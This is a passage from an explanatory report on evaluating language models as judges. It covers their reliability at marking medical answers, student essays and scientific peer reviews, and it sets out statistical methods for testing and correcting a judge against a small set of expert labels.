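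Judges are also unreliable when the right response depends on something the user left out. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with human raters, including two independent clinicians, on 50 answers to questions that lacked information. GPT-5.5 wrongly passed 16 answers and wrongly failed one. Claude Opus wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed three, and the Gemini and Grok judges also wrongly passed more answers than they wrongly failed. The judges agreed with one another, so a jury of them would have passed many of the same bad answers.

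Current language models can therefore judge whether a reply contains something a clinician has specified, whether a chatbot gave in to a request, and how well a summary reflects the patient's record. They are unreliable at judging demographic bias, irrelevant content, and whether a chatbot should have asked for more information before answering. They also rank answers to specialists' questions differently than specialists do.

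As with finance questions, whether a judge catches a medical error depends on what it knows or has been given, and small changes to a familiar fact can mislead even a strong model. In a study that Li and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human raters fell from a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts to 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts.

For this reason, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. A hospital could then use the judge to check whether every discharge letter lists the patient's medicines, and have a clinician decide whether those medicines suit the patient.

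## Marking student essays and reviewing scientific papers

A language model can check whether a discharge letter lists the patient's medicines, but no similar check can settle whether a psychology essay deserves 62 or 68, or whether a flaw in a scientific paper is serious enough to delay publication. Competent examiners and referees disagree on these questions, often for good reasons. A model can therefore agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still contradict any given expert quite often. So the case for using a model as a judge depends more on whether its errors tend in one direction and on what experts provide besides a mark.

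### Essays from three universities

In OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026), a team of UK psychologists and AI researchers tested language models as essay markers. They collected 761 psychology essays that 125 student volunteers had submitted for formal assessment between 2022 and 2025. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each essay from 0 to 100, and the team compared these marks with the human examiners' official marks.

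The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model, varying how much of the marking rubric the prompt contained, whether it described the usual spread of marks, and how it told the model to reason. They chose each model's best prompt using 153 of the 761 essays, then used it on all of them, so the results may slightly overstate the models' performance. They also averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The table compares that average with the official marks.

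| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

British universities group marks into bands, most of them ten points wide, such as 60 to 69 for an upper second. If essays are spread evenly across the bands and errors follow a bell curve, marks that are off by 5.2 points on average fall in the right band about half the time, and marks off by 8.3 points about 36% of the time. The results from Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan are close to these estimates. Cambridge had the same average error as Nottingham but more marks in the right band, perhaps because many of its marks are near the middle of a band, where a small error doesn't change the band.

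OPRAISE compared these results with the agreement expected between human markers across the sector, which is often moderate. By weighted kappa, the models came close to that level at Cambridge and fell short of it at the other two universities. A second examiner marking the same essays would be a better benchmark than a sector-wide norm, because agreement between examiners probably varies between universities too. If examiners at Manchester Metropolitan agree with one another less than examiners elsewhere, the models' results there are not as poor as they look.

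The three samples differ in more than size. The essays came from 50 modules and 87 assignments, and they included coursework, open-book exams taken at home and supervised exams. OPRAISE suggests that the design of the assessments, the students and the culture of each university could have affected the results, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Whatever the cause, the third premise fails within one subject in one country. A university that had seen only the Cambridge figures would have had no reason to expect that the same models would choose the wrong band for 65% of essays at Manchester Metropolitan.

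The models' marks were very repeatable. When the team had them re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave an identical mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed with one another more than with the examiners, with a weighted kappa above 0.74 for every pair. All three chose the same band for 56% of the essays, but their combined mark fell in the examiners' band for only about 44%, so when all three agreed on a band, the examiners had chosen a different one at least a fifth of the time.

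### Marks pulled towards the middle

Every model marked the best essays lower than examiners did and the worst essays higher. On average, an essay that examiners marked at 75 got several points less from the models, and one marked at 50 got several points more. The models and examiners agreed on average in the upper 50s to low 60s, near the middle of each university's range. A first starts at 70, so an essay that examiners marked at 75 could miss a first if a model marked it instead.

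Some of this would happen with a second human examiner too. Examiners' marks involve some luck, and an essay with a very high mark is more likely to have had good luck than bad. Suppose two examiners both give an average mark of 60, and their marks correlate at 0.65. Essays that the first examiner marks at 75 will get an average of about 70 from the second (60 + 0.65 × 15).

The models' marks also covered a narrower range than the examiners', so luck doesn't explain everything. OPRAISE measured this with a score that equals 1 when a model's marks are spread as widely as the human marks. The scores ran from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

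The models' narrow range of marks is partly a side effect of aiming for small errors. If a model's marks correlate at 0.6 with the examiners' marks, its squared errors are smallest when its marks spread only 0.6 times as widely as theirs. The OPRAISE team weighted the models by the size of those errors, which favours a model that keeps its marks near the middle. This lowers the average error, but it tends to give the strongest students marks that are too low and the weakest students marks that are too high. Some prompts told the models how marks are usually distributed and instructed them to correct for the narrow range, but the best-performing model's marks were still too close together. Averaging the three models didn't help either, because they all erred in the same direction.

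The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences, a wider vocabulary or more words that connect ideas. These effects were small, though vocabulary had a small-to-medium effect on the combined mark. Better students writing longer essays in richer language would not explain this pattern, because the same features had almost no relationship with the examiners' marks. OPRAISE warns that AI marking could disadvantage some groups of students more than others, partly because of this sensitivity to language.

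### Comparing essays instead of marking them

No More Marking, a British organisation, uses pairwise comparison instead of marks. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* describes the organisation's 2025 trial, in which 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12 at 44 secondary schools wrote a short piece about improving the environment. Teachers and an AI judge both compared pairs of pieces, and the AI made every decision twice to counter position bias. The AI agreed with 81% of the teachers' 3,640 decisions. In the organisation's previous assessment of that age group, teachers had agreed with one another 87% of the time.

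As with OpenAI's grader for office work, a small gap in agreement may mean a larger gap in accuracy. On the same assumptions, each teacher is right about 93% of the time and the AI about 86%, so the AI makes about twice as many mistakes. But the 87% agreement between teachers comes from a different assessment, whose pairs may have been easier to tell apart.

The AI and the teachers disagreed most often when the two pieces had similar scores, which is where even a sensible judge is most likely to make mistakes. No More Marking also reviewed a sample of the biggest disagreements. Some teachers accepted that handwriting had swayed them and that the AI was probably right, and others had clicked the wrong button. This is reassuring about large errors, but reviewing disagreements can't reveal pairs that the AI and the teacher both got wrong. No More Marking was also testing its own method, so an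 independent replication would be stronger evidence.

Software turns the verdicts into a score for each pupil. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every piece of writing a number and assumes that the result of a comparison depends only on the gap between two numbers, *a* and *b*:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The chance is 50% with a gap of 0, 73% with a gap of 1, and 95% with a gap of 3. The software searches for the numbers that best fit all the verdicts.

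Having a model compare pieces in pairs removes the effect of its tendency to mark towards the middle. A model that would give two essays 68 and 56, where an examiner would give 75 and 50, still puts them in the right order. Comparison also doesn't depend on what a 65 means at a particular university. Because each piece can appear in several pairs, a few wrong verdicts need not ruin its score.

Yet the pull towards the middle can't be the main reason for OPRAISE's poor results. Rank correlation is unaffected by it, and was still only 0.36 to 0.65. If the marks follow a bell curve, those correlations mean that the models put two randomly chosen essays in the examiners' order about 73% of the time at Cambridge, 67% at Nottingham and 62% at Manchester Metropolitan. No More Marking's 81% is better, but its pupils all answered the same question, and their writing probably varied more in quality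 than undergraduates' essays do. Only a trial of both methods on the same essays could show how much of the difference comes from comparing essays. Comparing may not be the cause, since it did not always beat rubric marking in the legal research in *SoK*.

A judge that favours long essays will also favour them when comparing two essays, so comparison doesn't remove that bias. Comparison also ranks the essays without determining who passes, so someone still has to set the boundaries. No More Marking thinks an assessment with no human judging would be possible but advises against doing this routinely. It recommends that teachers make 10% of the decisions so that they keep checking the AI and still read their pupils' work. At one school, a head of department made that share of the decisions for a year group of 269 pupils in 72 minutes.

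### What scientists made of the AI reviewers' criticisms

A referee's report on a scientific paper contains a recommendation, but authors learn more from its criticisms. Recommendations are also a poor yardstick, given how often the paired NeurIPS committees disagreed. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore compared human and AI reviewers one criticism at a time:

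1. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, for which the original manuscript and the referees' reports are both public.
2. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review each manuscript. The models could read the supplementary files and code and search the web, though not the publishers' sites. Each could make up to five criticisms and had to support them with quotations.
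3. They split the human reports into single criticisms, which gave 2,960 criticisms in all.
4. They recruited 45 scientists from matching subfields, who spent 469 hours rating the criticisms. A scientist first decided whether a criticism was correct, then how much it mattered (from 0 to 2), and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A wrong criticism got no further ratings.

The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, well evidenced and of the highest importance.

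| Reviewer | Correct | Importance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini all made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the best human, by about 12 points (p = 0.009), while Claude's and Gemini's scores were not significantly different from the best human's.

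The limit of five criticisms probably helps the models on a measure based on the share of criticisms that are good, because a referee who adds six small corrections to four serious objections lowers her score. Kim and colleagues, however, regard the limit as a stricter test for the models. The best human reviewers' criticisms passed all three tests 544 times and GPT-5.2's passed 259 times. Both counts include some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated 27 of the papers. An editor would get about twice as many good points from the best referee, but also many more weak ones. When the scientists judged whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2's equalled or beat the best human's 48.6% of the time.

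The models also had an advantage on evidence, because their prompt required quotations and *Nature*'s referees had no such instruction. All the papers had been published, so the study can't show whether a model would recognise one that should be rejected.

When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, but on how much it mattered only 59.9% of the time. The models' advantage is mostly in importance, the quality the scientists rated least consistently.

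Kim and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the scientists' rating. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, a little more than they agreed with one another. But a rater that called every criticism correct would have agreed with a scientist about 89% of the time, because both scientists called 743 of the 908 doubly rated criticisms correct and they differed on 14.2%. The automatic ratings were also much higher for some reviewers than the scientists' ratings. On a benchmark of 78 papers, 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 60.0% in the scientists' ratings. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 75.5% and 53.1%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro they were 53.4% and 50.2%. The two sets of ratings don't cover exactly the same papers, but a difference of 29 points for one model and 3 for another looks like systematic error, and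 it would be easy to miss in the agreement rates.

### Faults the models share

The scientists also wrote comments, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 weaknesses and six strengths. Five weaknesses made up nearly three quarters of the 260 complaints:

- demanding something that the field doesn't normally expect (54 comments)
- making harsh or irrelevant demands (46)
- claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it (37)
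- repeating what the other AI reviewers had said (28)
- writing vague or long-winded criticism that asked for no particular change (24)

GPT-5.2, for example, criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. A physicist replied that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps those details internally and doesn't expect authors to release them. The criticism was accurate but irrelevant by the field's standards. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air pollution study ignored a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript described a correction for it over several lines. Better handling of long documents could fix the second mistake. The first is harder to fix because field norms, like software maintainers' preferences, are often unwritten.

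The models were better than referees at tedious work. The scientists praised the models' statistical checks in 45 comments and their reading of the submitted code in 28. One scientist admitted to not regularly looking at code because it takes too long.

Journals usually ask several referees to review a paper because they notice different things. To measure how much reviewers overlap, Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another and counted the pairs that made the same point about the same part of the paper. They used GPT-5.4 to identify these matches and corrected the totals for its error rate. About 3% of pairs from two human reviewers matched, compared with about 21% from two AI reviewers.

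The sevenfold ratio overstates the difference, because human reviews are longer. Two reviewers who each make five criticisms and share two of them match on 2 of 25 pairs, or 8%. If they each make ten and share four, they match on 4 of 100 pairs, or 4%, although they share the same proportion of their criticisms. Even so, if 21% of the pairs match between two AI reviews of about four criticisms each, that is nearly four matches, so the reviews would mostly repeat each other.

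This repetition matters more when a journal replaces several referees than when it replaces one. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a given human's criticisms and another human raised 25.8%, so swapping a single referee for a model loses little variety. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46.3%, whereas three independent reviewers who each raised about 26% would together have raised about 59%. The three models commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that the human had criticised, but their comments often differed from the human's. Of the models' criticisms, 26% matched nothing in any human review, and about 82% of those were correct.

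In July 2026 researchers from Stanford and Bocconi universities reported at a machine-learning conference that AI reviews reduce the diversity of opinion among reviewers, according to ThePrint. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* considers the same risk when people write reviews with a model's help. Two referees who read the same AI assessment can repeat its mistakes and overlook the same problems, so the paper suggests that giving it to only one of them may be better. Editors may not be able to enforce this, because in a survey of more than 1,600 researchers cited by Kim and colleagues, over half of reviewers had already used AI tools for reviewing, in some cases against the rules.

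### Popular reviews and planted errors

AAAI-26, a major AI conference, produced an AI review for each of its 22,977 main-track submissions in less than 24 hours, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). An optional survey of authors, reviewers and the people who oversee the reviewers received 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for further research.

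This survey result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that models make more false criticisms. But they compared the models with the best of up to three referees at a selective journal, and the models did at least as well as the worst referee on correctness. Conference reviewers may be closer to the worst referee than to the best. People who chose to answer the survey may also like AI reviews more than those who ignored it, and liking a review is weaker evidence than checking its claims against the paper.

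Planted errors allow a firmer test because the researchers know the right answer. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues used language models to repeat a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read clinical trial reports with deliberate flaws, such as faulty randomisation. According to GeekWeek's Polish news report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the human reviewers found 27% of the errors, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and even the weakest of the 15 models tested found more than half.

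Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a model doesn't stop looking. The 2008 reviewers hadn't been told to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper. A detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which were the models' main weakness in Kim and colleagues' study. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and a search that doesn't stop early is useful even if someone then has to remove the false alarms. Finding errors is also a separate ability from judging quality. GPT-6 Luna found 86% of the planted errors but was close to useless at predicting which chatbots people prefer in Han and Kim's test.

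### Reviews judged without the paper

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University concluded that AI reviews are better than human ones however one looks at the data, a much bolder claim than Kim and colleagues made. King and Worthington run rapidPeer, a service that pays reviewers to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. As Times Higher Education reports, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from 2019 to 2026 and had Claude Opus write an equivalent review for each. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews in each pair using rapidPeer's own criteria, and preferred the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King and Worthington's paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

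The perfect score is the weaker of the two results, because a judge that simply preferred AI-written reviews would also choose them every time, regardless of their content. Since GPT-5.5's verdict never varied, its kappa with the editors would be zero no matter how often the editors chose the same review as it did. The AI reviewer and the judge came from different companies, which rules out simple self-preference but not shared biases or errors.

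The editors' verdicts are better evidence, but there were few of them. Three editors judging ten pairs each would give 30 verdicts, and an 87% share fits 26 wins out of 30. If all 30 verdicts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The actual range is wider because the editors judged the same ten pairs.

Musgrave, a political scientist, raised a more basic objection in his newsletter. The judges saw the two reviews but not the paper, so they could assess how well a review read but not whether it was right. To someone who hasn't read the paper, a false claim that it lacks a control group looks as good as a true one. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study did read the papers, and correctness was the only quality on which all three models scored below the best human. King and Worthington's design therefore leaves out the quality on which AI reviewers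 are most likely to do worse than humans.

Musgrave also notes that the study ran no placebo test to separate the effect of a review's style from that of its content, although it acknowledges that models tend to prefer AI-written text. Such a test could have a model rewrite each human review in the AI's style without changing its points, to see whether the human reviews started to win. He adds that a good referee picks out the few points that matter instead of covering a rubric, and that the sample is too small and narrow to support the claim that AI "dominates" human review.

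Musgrave got some of these objections from Claude Opus 5.5, which he had asked to review the paper. He found its review rapid and pointed, and recognised that it supports King and Worthington's case even though it criticises their evidence. He still rejected replacing human judgment with machine judgment.

### Why the two teams disagree about replacement

King and Worthington asked which of two reviews is better. Kim and colleagues also asked whether each criticism was true and what a group of reviewers would miss. Their two main objections to replacing human reviewers come from those extra questions. A study that compares one AI review with one human review, without reference to the paper, can't detect either problem.

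The models differed too. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which several newer versions have since overtaken. Newer models may make fewer false criticisms, but there is less reason to expect them to become more varied, since *Great Models Think Alike* found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

The two teams also disagree less than their headlines suggest. King and Worthington warn that AI could push science towards conventional ideas, and King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science. They would also keep a human editor. Under the proposal they consider most realistic, an author would submit the paper with an AI review, generated from the journal's official prompt, and a reply to it. The editor could run a second AI review with private prompts and would ask for a human review only if it seemed necessary. King thinks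 the process could take a week and a half, whereas Kim and colleagues put the median time from submission to publication at major journals at 100 to 160 days. Kim and colleagues found that a model could take one referee's place with little loss of variety. The teams mainly disagree about whether journals should stop routinely asking for human reviews.

The author's reply would correct many of the AI review's mistaken criticisms, because the author knows the paper best and has every reason to point out that a supposedly missing correction is in the methods section. The reply wouldn't reveal flaws that the review overlooked, since an author has no reason to volunteer them. The editor's private AI review might catch them, but in Kim and colleagues' data a second model mostly repeated the first.

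## Testing and correcting a judge with a few expert labels

As the essays from three universities showed, a published agreement figure is a poor guide to how a judge will do on other work. An organisation can find out how a judge will do on its own work by having its experts record verdicts, called labels, on a small random sample of the items the judge will handle. With a few hundred labels, it can test whether the judge is as good as one of its experts, correct an average the judge has produced, or work out which of the judge's verdicts to accept and which to pass to a person.

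### Testing whether a judge can take an expert's place

Comparing a judge's kappa with the experts' own doesn't settle whether the judge can replace one of them, because there is no agreed rule for how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that ends in a yes or a no. Suppose three food-safety inspectors and a judge have each labelled the same 100 answers from the cooking website. The test then has six steps:

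1. Set the first inspector's labels aside.
2. For each answer, check how closely the judge agrees with the other two inspectors, and how closely the first inspector agrees with them.
3. Count the answers on which the judge does at least as well as the first inspector, and those on which she does at least as well as the judge. Answers on which they do equally well count for both.
4. Use a significance test to check that the judge isn't behind her by more than a margin fixed in advance.
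5. Repeat with each of the other inspectors, and adjust the results for having run several tests.
6. Accept the judge if it passes against at least half of the inspectors.

The test allows the judge a margin because people cost more than a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 20 points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the judge does at least as well as the first inspector on 85, and she does at least as well as the judge on 90. The judge is 5 points behind, but with only 100 answers the true gap could plausibly be as large as 13 points. That is within the 20-point margin but not the 10-point one, so the same labels would let the judge replace an expert but not a crowd worker. A larger margin for experts makes economic sense, but it makes the test most lenient in the fields where mistakes tend to do the most harm. A hospital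 could choose a smaller margin or require the judge to pass against every expert.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompt, but none passed on MT-Bench. Results also varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, the models matched the human annotators on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

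### Swapping one label on a panel

The 2025 test needs the same people to label every item, which is impractical when a hundred clinicians can each spare time for ten answers. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a successor in November that needs only three or more labels per item, whoever gave them. It swaps one human label for the judge's and measures whether the panel's agreement falls:

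1. Draw items at random from the labelled set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the set.
2. Pick three human labels at random for each item, and calculate the panel's agreement over all the items as Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the judge's, and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the first alpha from the second, then add a margin for the loss you would accept.
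5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

By default, the margin is a tenth of the humans' disagreement. For a panel of three, that gives

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge is in two of the three pairs in a mixed panel, so a loss of 0.04 for the whole panel means that the judge's alpha with the humans is about 0.06 lower than the humans' alpha with one another, or roughly 0.54.

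The people who rated the machine-written summaries in SummEval, one of the datasets, had an alpha of 0.60. Adding GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54 and adding GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.52, and both drops were larger than the margin allows. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65. A judge that stays inside the margin on average can still fail if its result varies a lot between repeats, which is more likely with few items.

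Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). When each judge could use whichever of up to five prompting methods suited it, the number rose to 95 (47%). The second figure is slightly inflated, because trying several methods gives a borderline judge more chances to pass by luck. In 49 of the 71 passes, the judge raised the panel's agreement, which suggests it was closer to the group's shared view than a typical member was.

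Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. Every text judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about persuasion. Judges could also do poorly on tasks where humans agreed closely. On a dataset called Loneliness, the humans' alpha was 0.90, but no judge kept the panel's alpha above 0.61.

One dataset allowed a check on the test itself, because its pictures had known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

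About 100 items are often enough to test a judge. Judges that passed with 300 items needed a median of only 111 to pass, and in simulations with 100 items the test accepted 88% of the judges that were better than the humans. With three labels per item, 100 items require about 300 labels.

Choosing the items carefully can reduce the number of labels needed to measure a judge's agreement with experts. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) has several other models score every item and calculates how well the judge agrees with them. It then draws 20 random subsets and sends experts only the one where this agreement is closest to its value across all items. Across 15 datasets, this cut the average error in estimating agreement with experts by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. The estimated saving for one medical dataset was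 $1,041.67.

The gain was smaller for the decision that matters to a hospital, whether the judge clears a fixed threshold. Metric Match did better than random selection in about 65% of comparisons. The method also assumes that a subset typical of how much the models agree with each other will be typical of how much they agree with experts. This assumption is less likely to hold if the judge and the other models share mistakes that experts would catch.

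### What a pass does not show

Passing Omar and colleagues' test supports replacing one expert on a panel with the judge, but not the whole panel, because two thirds of the mixed panel in the test is still human. Suppose three experts each label 80% of answers correctly and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote is right on about 90%. A judge as good as one expert is right on 80%, so replacing the whole panel with it roughly doubles the errors.

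A sample of 100 items is also too small to measure rare errors well. If a particular dangerous mistake occurs in one item in 200, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains no example of it. Even if the judge makes no dangerous mistakes on the 100 items, its true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 3%, or 300 in 10,000 discharge letters. A developer who worries about a particular error should write examples of it and test the judge on those, as researchers did when they planted flaws in clinical trial reports.

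Low human agreement also weakens the test, because the margin grows as agreement falls. In one dataset, people comparing pairs of generated videos had an alpha of only 0.04, which gives a margin of 0.096. A judge that labelled at random would lower that alpha by about 0.03, well within the margin. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a random judge never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 but began to pass below it, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The 2025 test tends to err in the opposite direction, because there is rarely enough evidence to accept any judge when annotators are inconsistent.

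Neither test can detect errors that the judge shares with the people who labelled the items. A judge can also pass while disagreeing with a minority. Four models passed when compared with the whole group of people who had rated a set of chatbot conversations for safety. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

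### Working out the true pass rate

A judge that fails a replacement test can still be useful for averages, because an average can be corrected if the judge's error rates are known. Suppose the cooking website's judge passes or rejects each answer, and a sample labelled by inspectors has shown how often it is wrong in each direction. Let θ be the true share of good answers and *p* the share that the judge passes. Let *q*₁ be the share of good answers that it passes, and *q*₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. The answers it passes are the good ones it recognised and the bad ones it missed:

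p = θ q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge passes 80% of all answers, 95% of the good ones, and rejects 60% of the bad ones, the true rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge's verdicts divide like this:

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 691 | 109 | 800 |
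| Judge rejects | 36 | 164 | 200 |
| Total | 727 | 273 | 1,000 |

About 14% of the answers the judge passes are bad (109 of 800). The formula corrects the average from 80% to 73%, but it doesn't show which answers are bad. Someone who wants to publish only good answers still has to read all 800 or find another way to narrow them down.

The formula also corrects a judge's bias towards one chatbot. The two invented judges from the earlier chatbot comparison gave chatbot A 43% and 53% of wins, although its true win rate was 40%. Applying the formula with each judge's own error rates gives (0.43 − 0.15) / 0.70 and (0.53 − 0.25) / 0.70, both equal to 40%.

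Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language model judges and added a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In simulations with 200 labels, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw verdicts almost never did, because the bias doesn't shrink as the judge reads more items.

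The correction can still be a poor use of expert time. Suppose inspectors label 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure the website judge's error rates. The corrected figure is then 73%, give or take about 7 points, even if the judge reads an unlimited number of answers. If the inspectors had instead labelled 200 random answers without the judge, the margin would have been about 6 points.

Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, when half the answers are good, a judge that is equally good at spotting good and bad answers must be right about 85% of the time before the correction beats estimating the share of good answers directly from the same labels. The required accuracy rises as the true share moves away from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

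### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses the experts' labels only to measure the judge's mistakes, although the same labels also say something directly about how many answers are good. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them for both. Its simplest version has three steps:

1. Have the judge assess every item, and record the share it passes.
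2. Have experts label a random sample, and subtract their pass rate from the judge's pass rate on the same sample.
3. Subtract that difference from the judge's overall rate.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts label 200 of them and pass 152 (76%), while the judge passes 164 of the same 200 (82%). The judge's pass rate was 6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 80 − 6 = 74%. This is lower than the experts' 76% because the judge's pass rate was 2 points higher on the sample than on all the answers, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many good ones.

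*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size, provided that the experts label a sample representative of the whole. However, a very poor judge can make it less precise than the experts' labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore weights the judge's contribution:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate on the sample)

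With λ = 1, the formula reduces to the simple version, and the website's estimate is 76 + (80 − 82) = 74%. With λ = 0, the estimate is the experts' 76%. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest margin of error, so λ is near zero when the judge is uninformative.

The number of labels this saves depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With the best weight and many unlabelled items, the squared margin of error is multiplied by 1 minus the squared correlation. In the example, the squared correlation is about 0.35, so the margin falls from 5.9 points to 4.8. Without the judge, the inspectors would have had to label about 300 answers instead of 200 to get the same precision.

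Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the method when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. At 0.4, 100 human labels give at most as precise an estimate as about 167 would alone, even if the judge labels thousands of items. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

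Arawjo warns most strongly against running significance tests directly on a judge's raw scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect" by the usual measures. This is probably because a consistent judge's scores have little random variation, so even a slight bias becomes statistically significant. For example, if a judge favours one of two equally good chatbots by 2 points in 100, then over 10,000 comparisons that bias looks like solid evidence that the chatbot is better. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant but false result, even though the set-up used several judges, two human raters and a separate validation set.

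Other researchers have tried using the judge selectively. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68.34% of the comparisons. The researchers trained a classifier to predict where the two would agree, then kept only the comparisons where agreement was likely.

### When a correction makes things worse

Both corrections assume that the labelled sample resembles the other items, but in different respects. The error-rate formula still works if the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same, but prediction-powered inference doesn't. Suppose the inspectors labelled their sample during a month when 90% of answers were good. The website judge's two kinds of mistake would then nearly cancel out, and its pass rate would be half a point too low. If the share of good answers later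 fell to 73%, the judge would pass 80% of them, and prediction-powered inference using the old labels would add half a point, giving 80.5%. The error-rate formula would still give 73%.

But a judge's error rates can change with the model whose answers it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, the number that the formula divides by. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on whether the answer is right. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when it judged answers by Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error in the numerator about elevenfold.

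Correcting a judge's scores is riskiest when a developer measures its error rates on one chatbot's answers and reuses them for another's. Suppose chatbot A is right 70% of the time and chatbot B 60%. The judge passes 90% of right answers from either, but rejects 80% of A's wrong answers and only 50% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more plausible. It will pass 69% of A's answers and 74% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 70% for A and 77% for B, which widens the worse chatbot's apparent lead from 5 points to 7.

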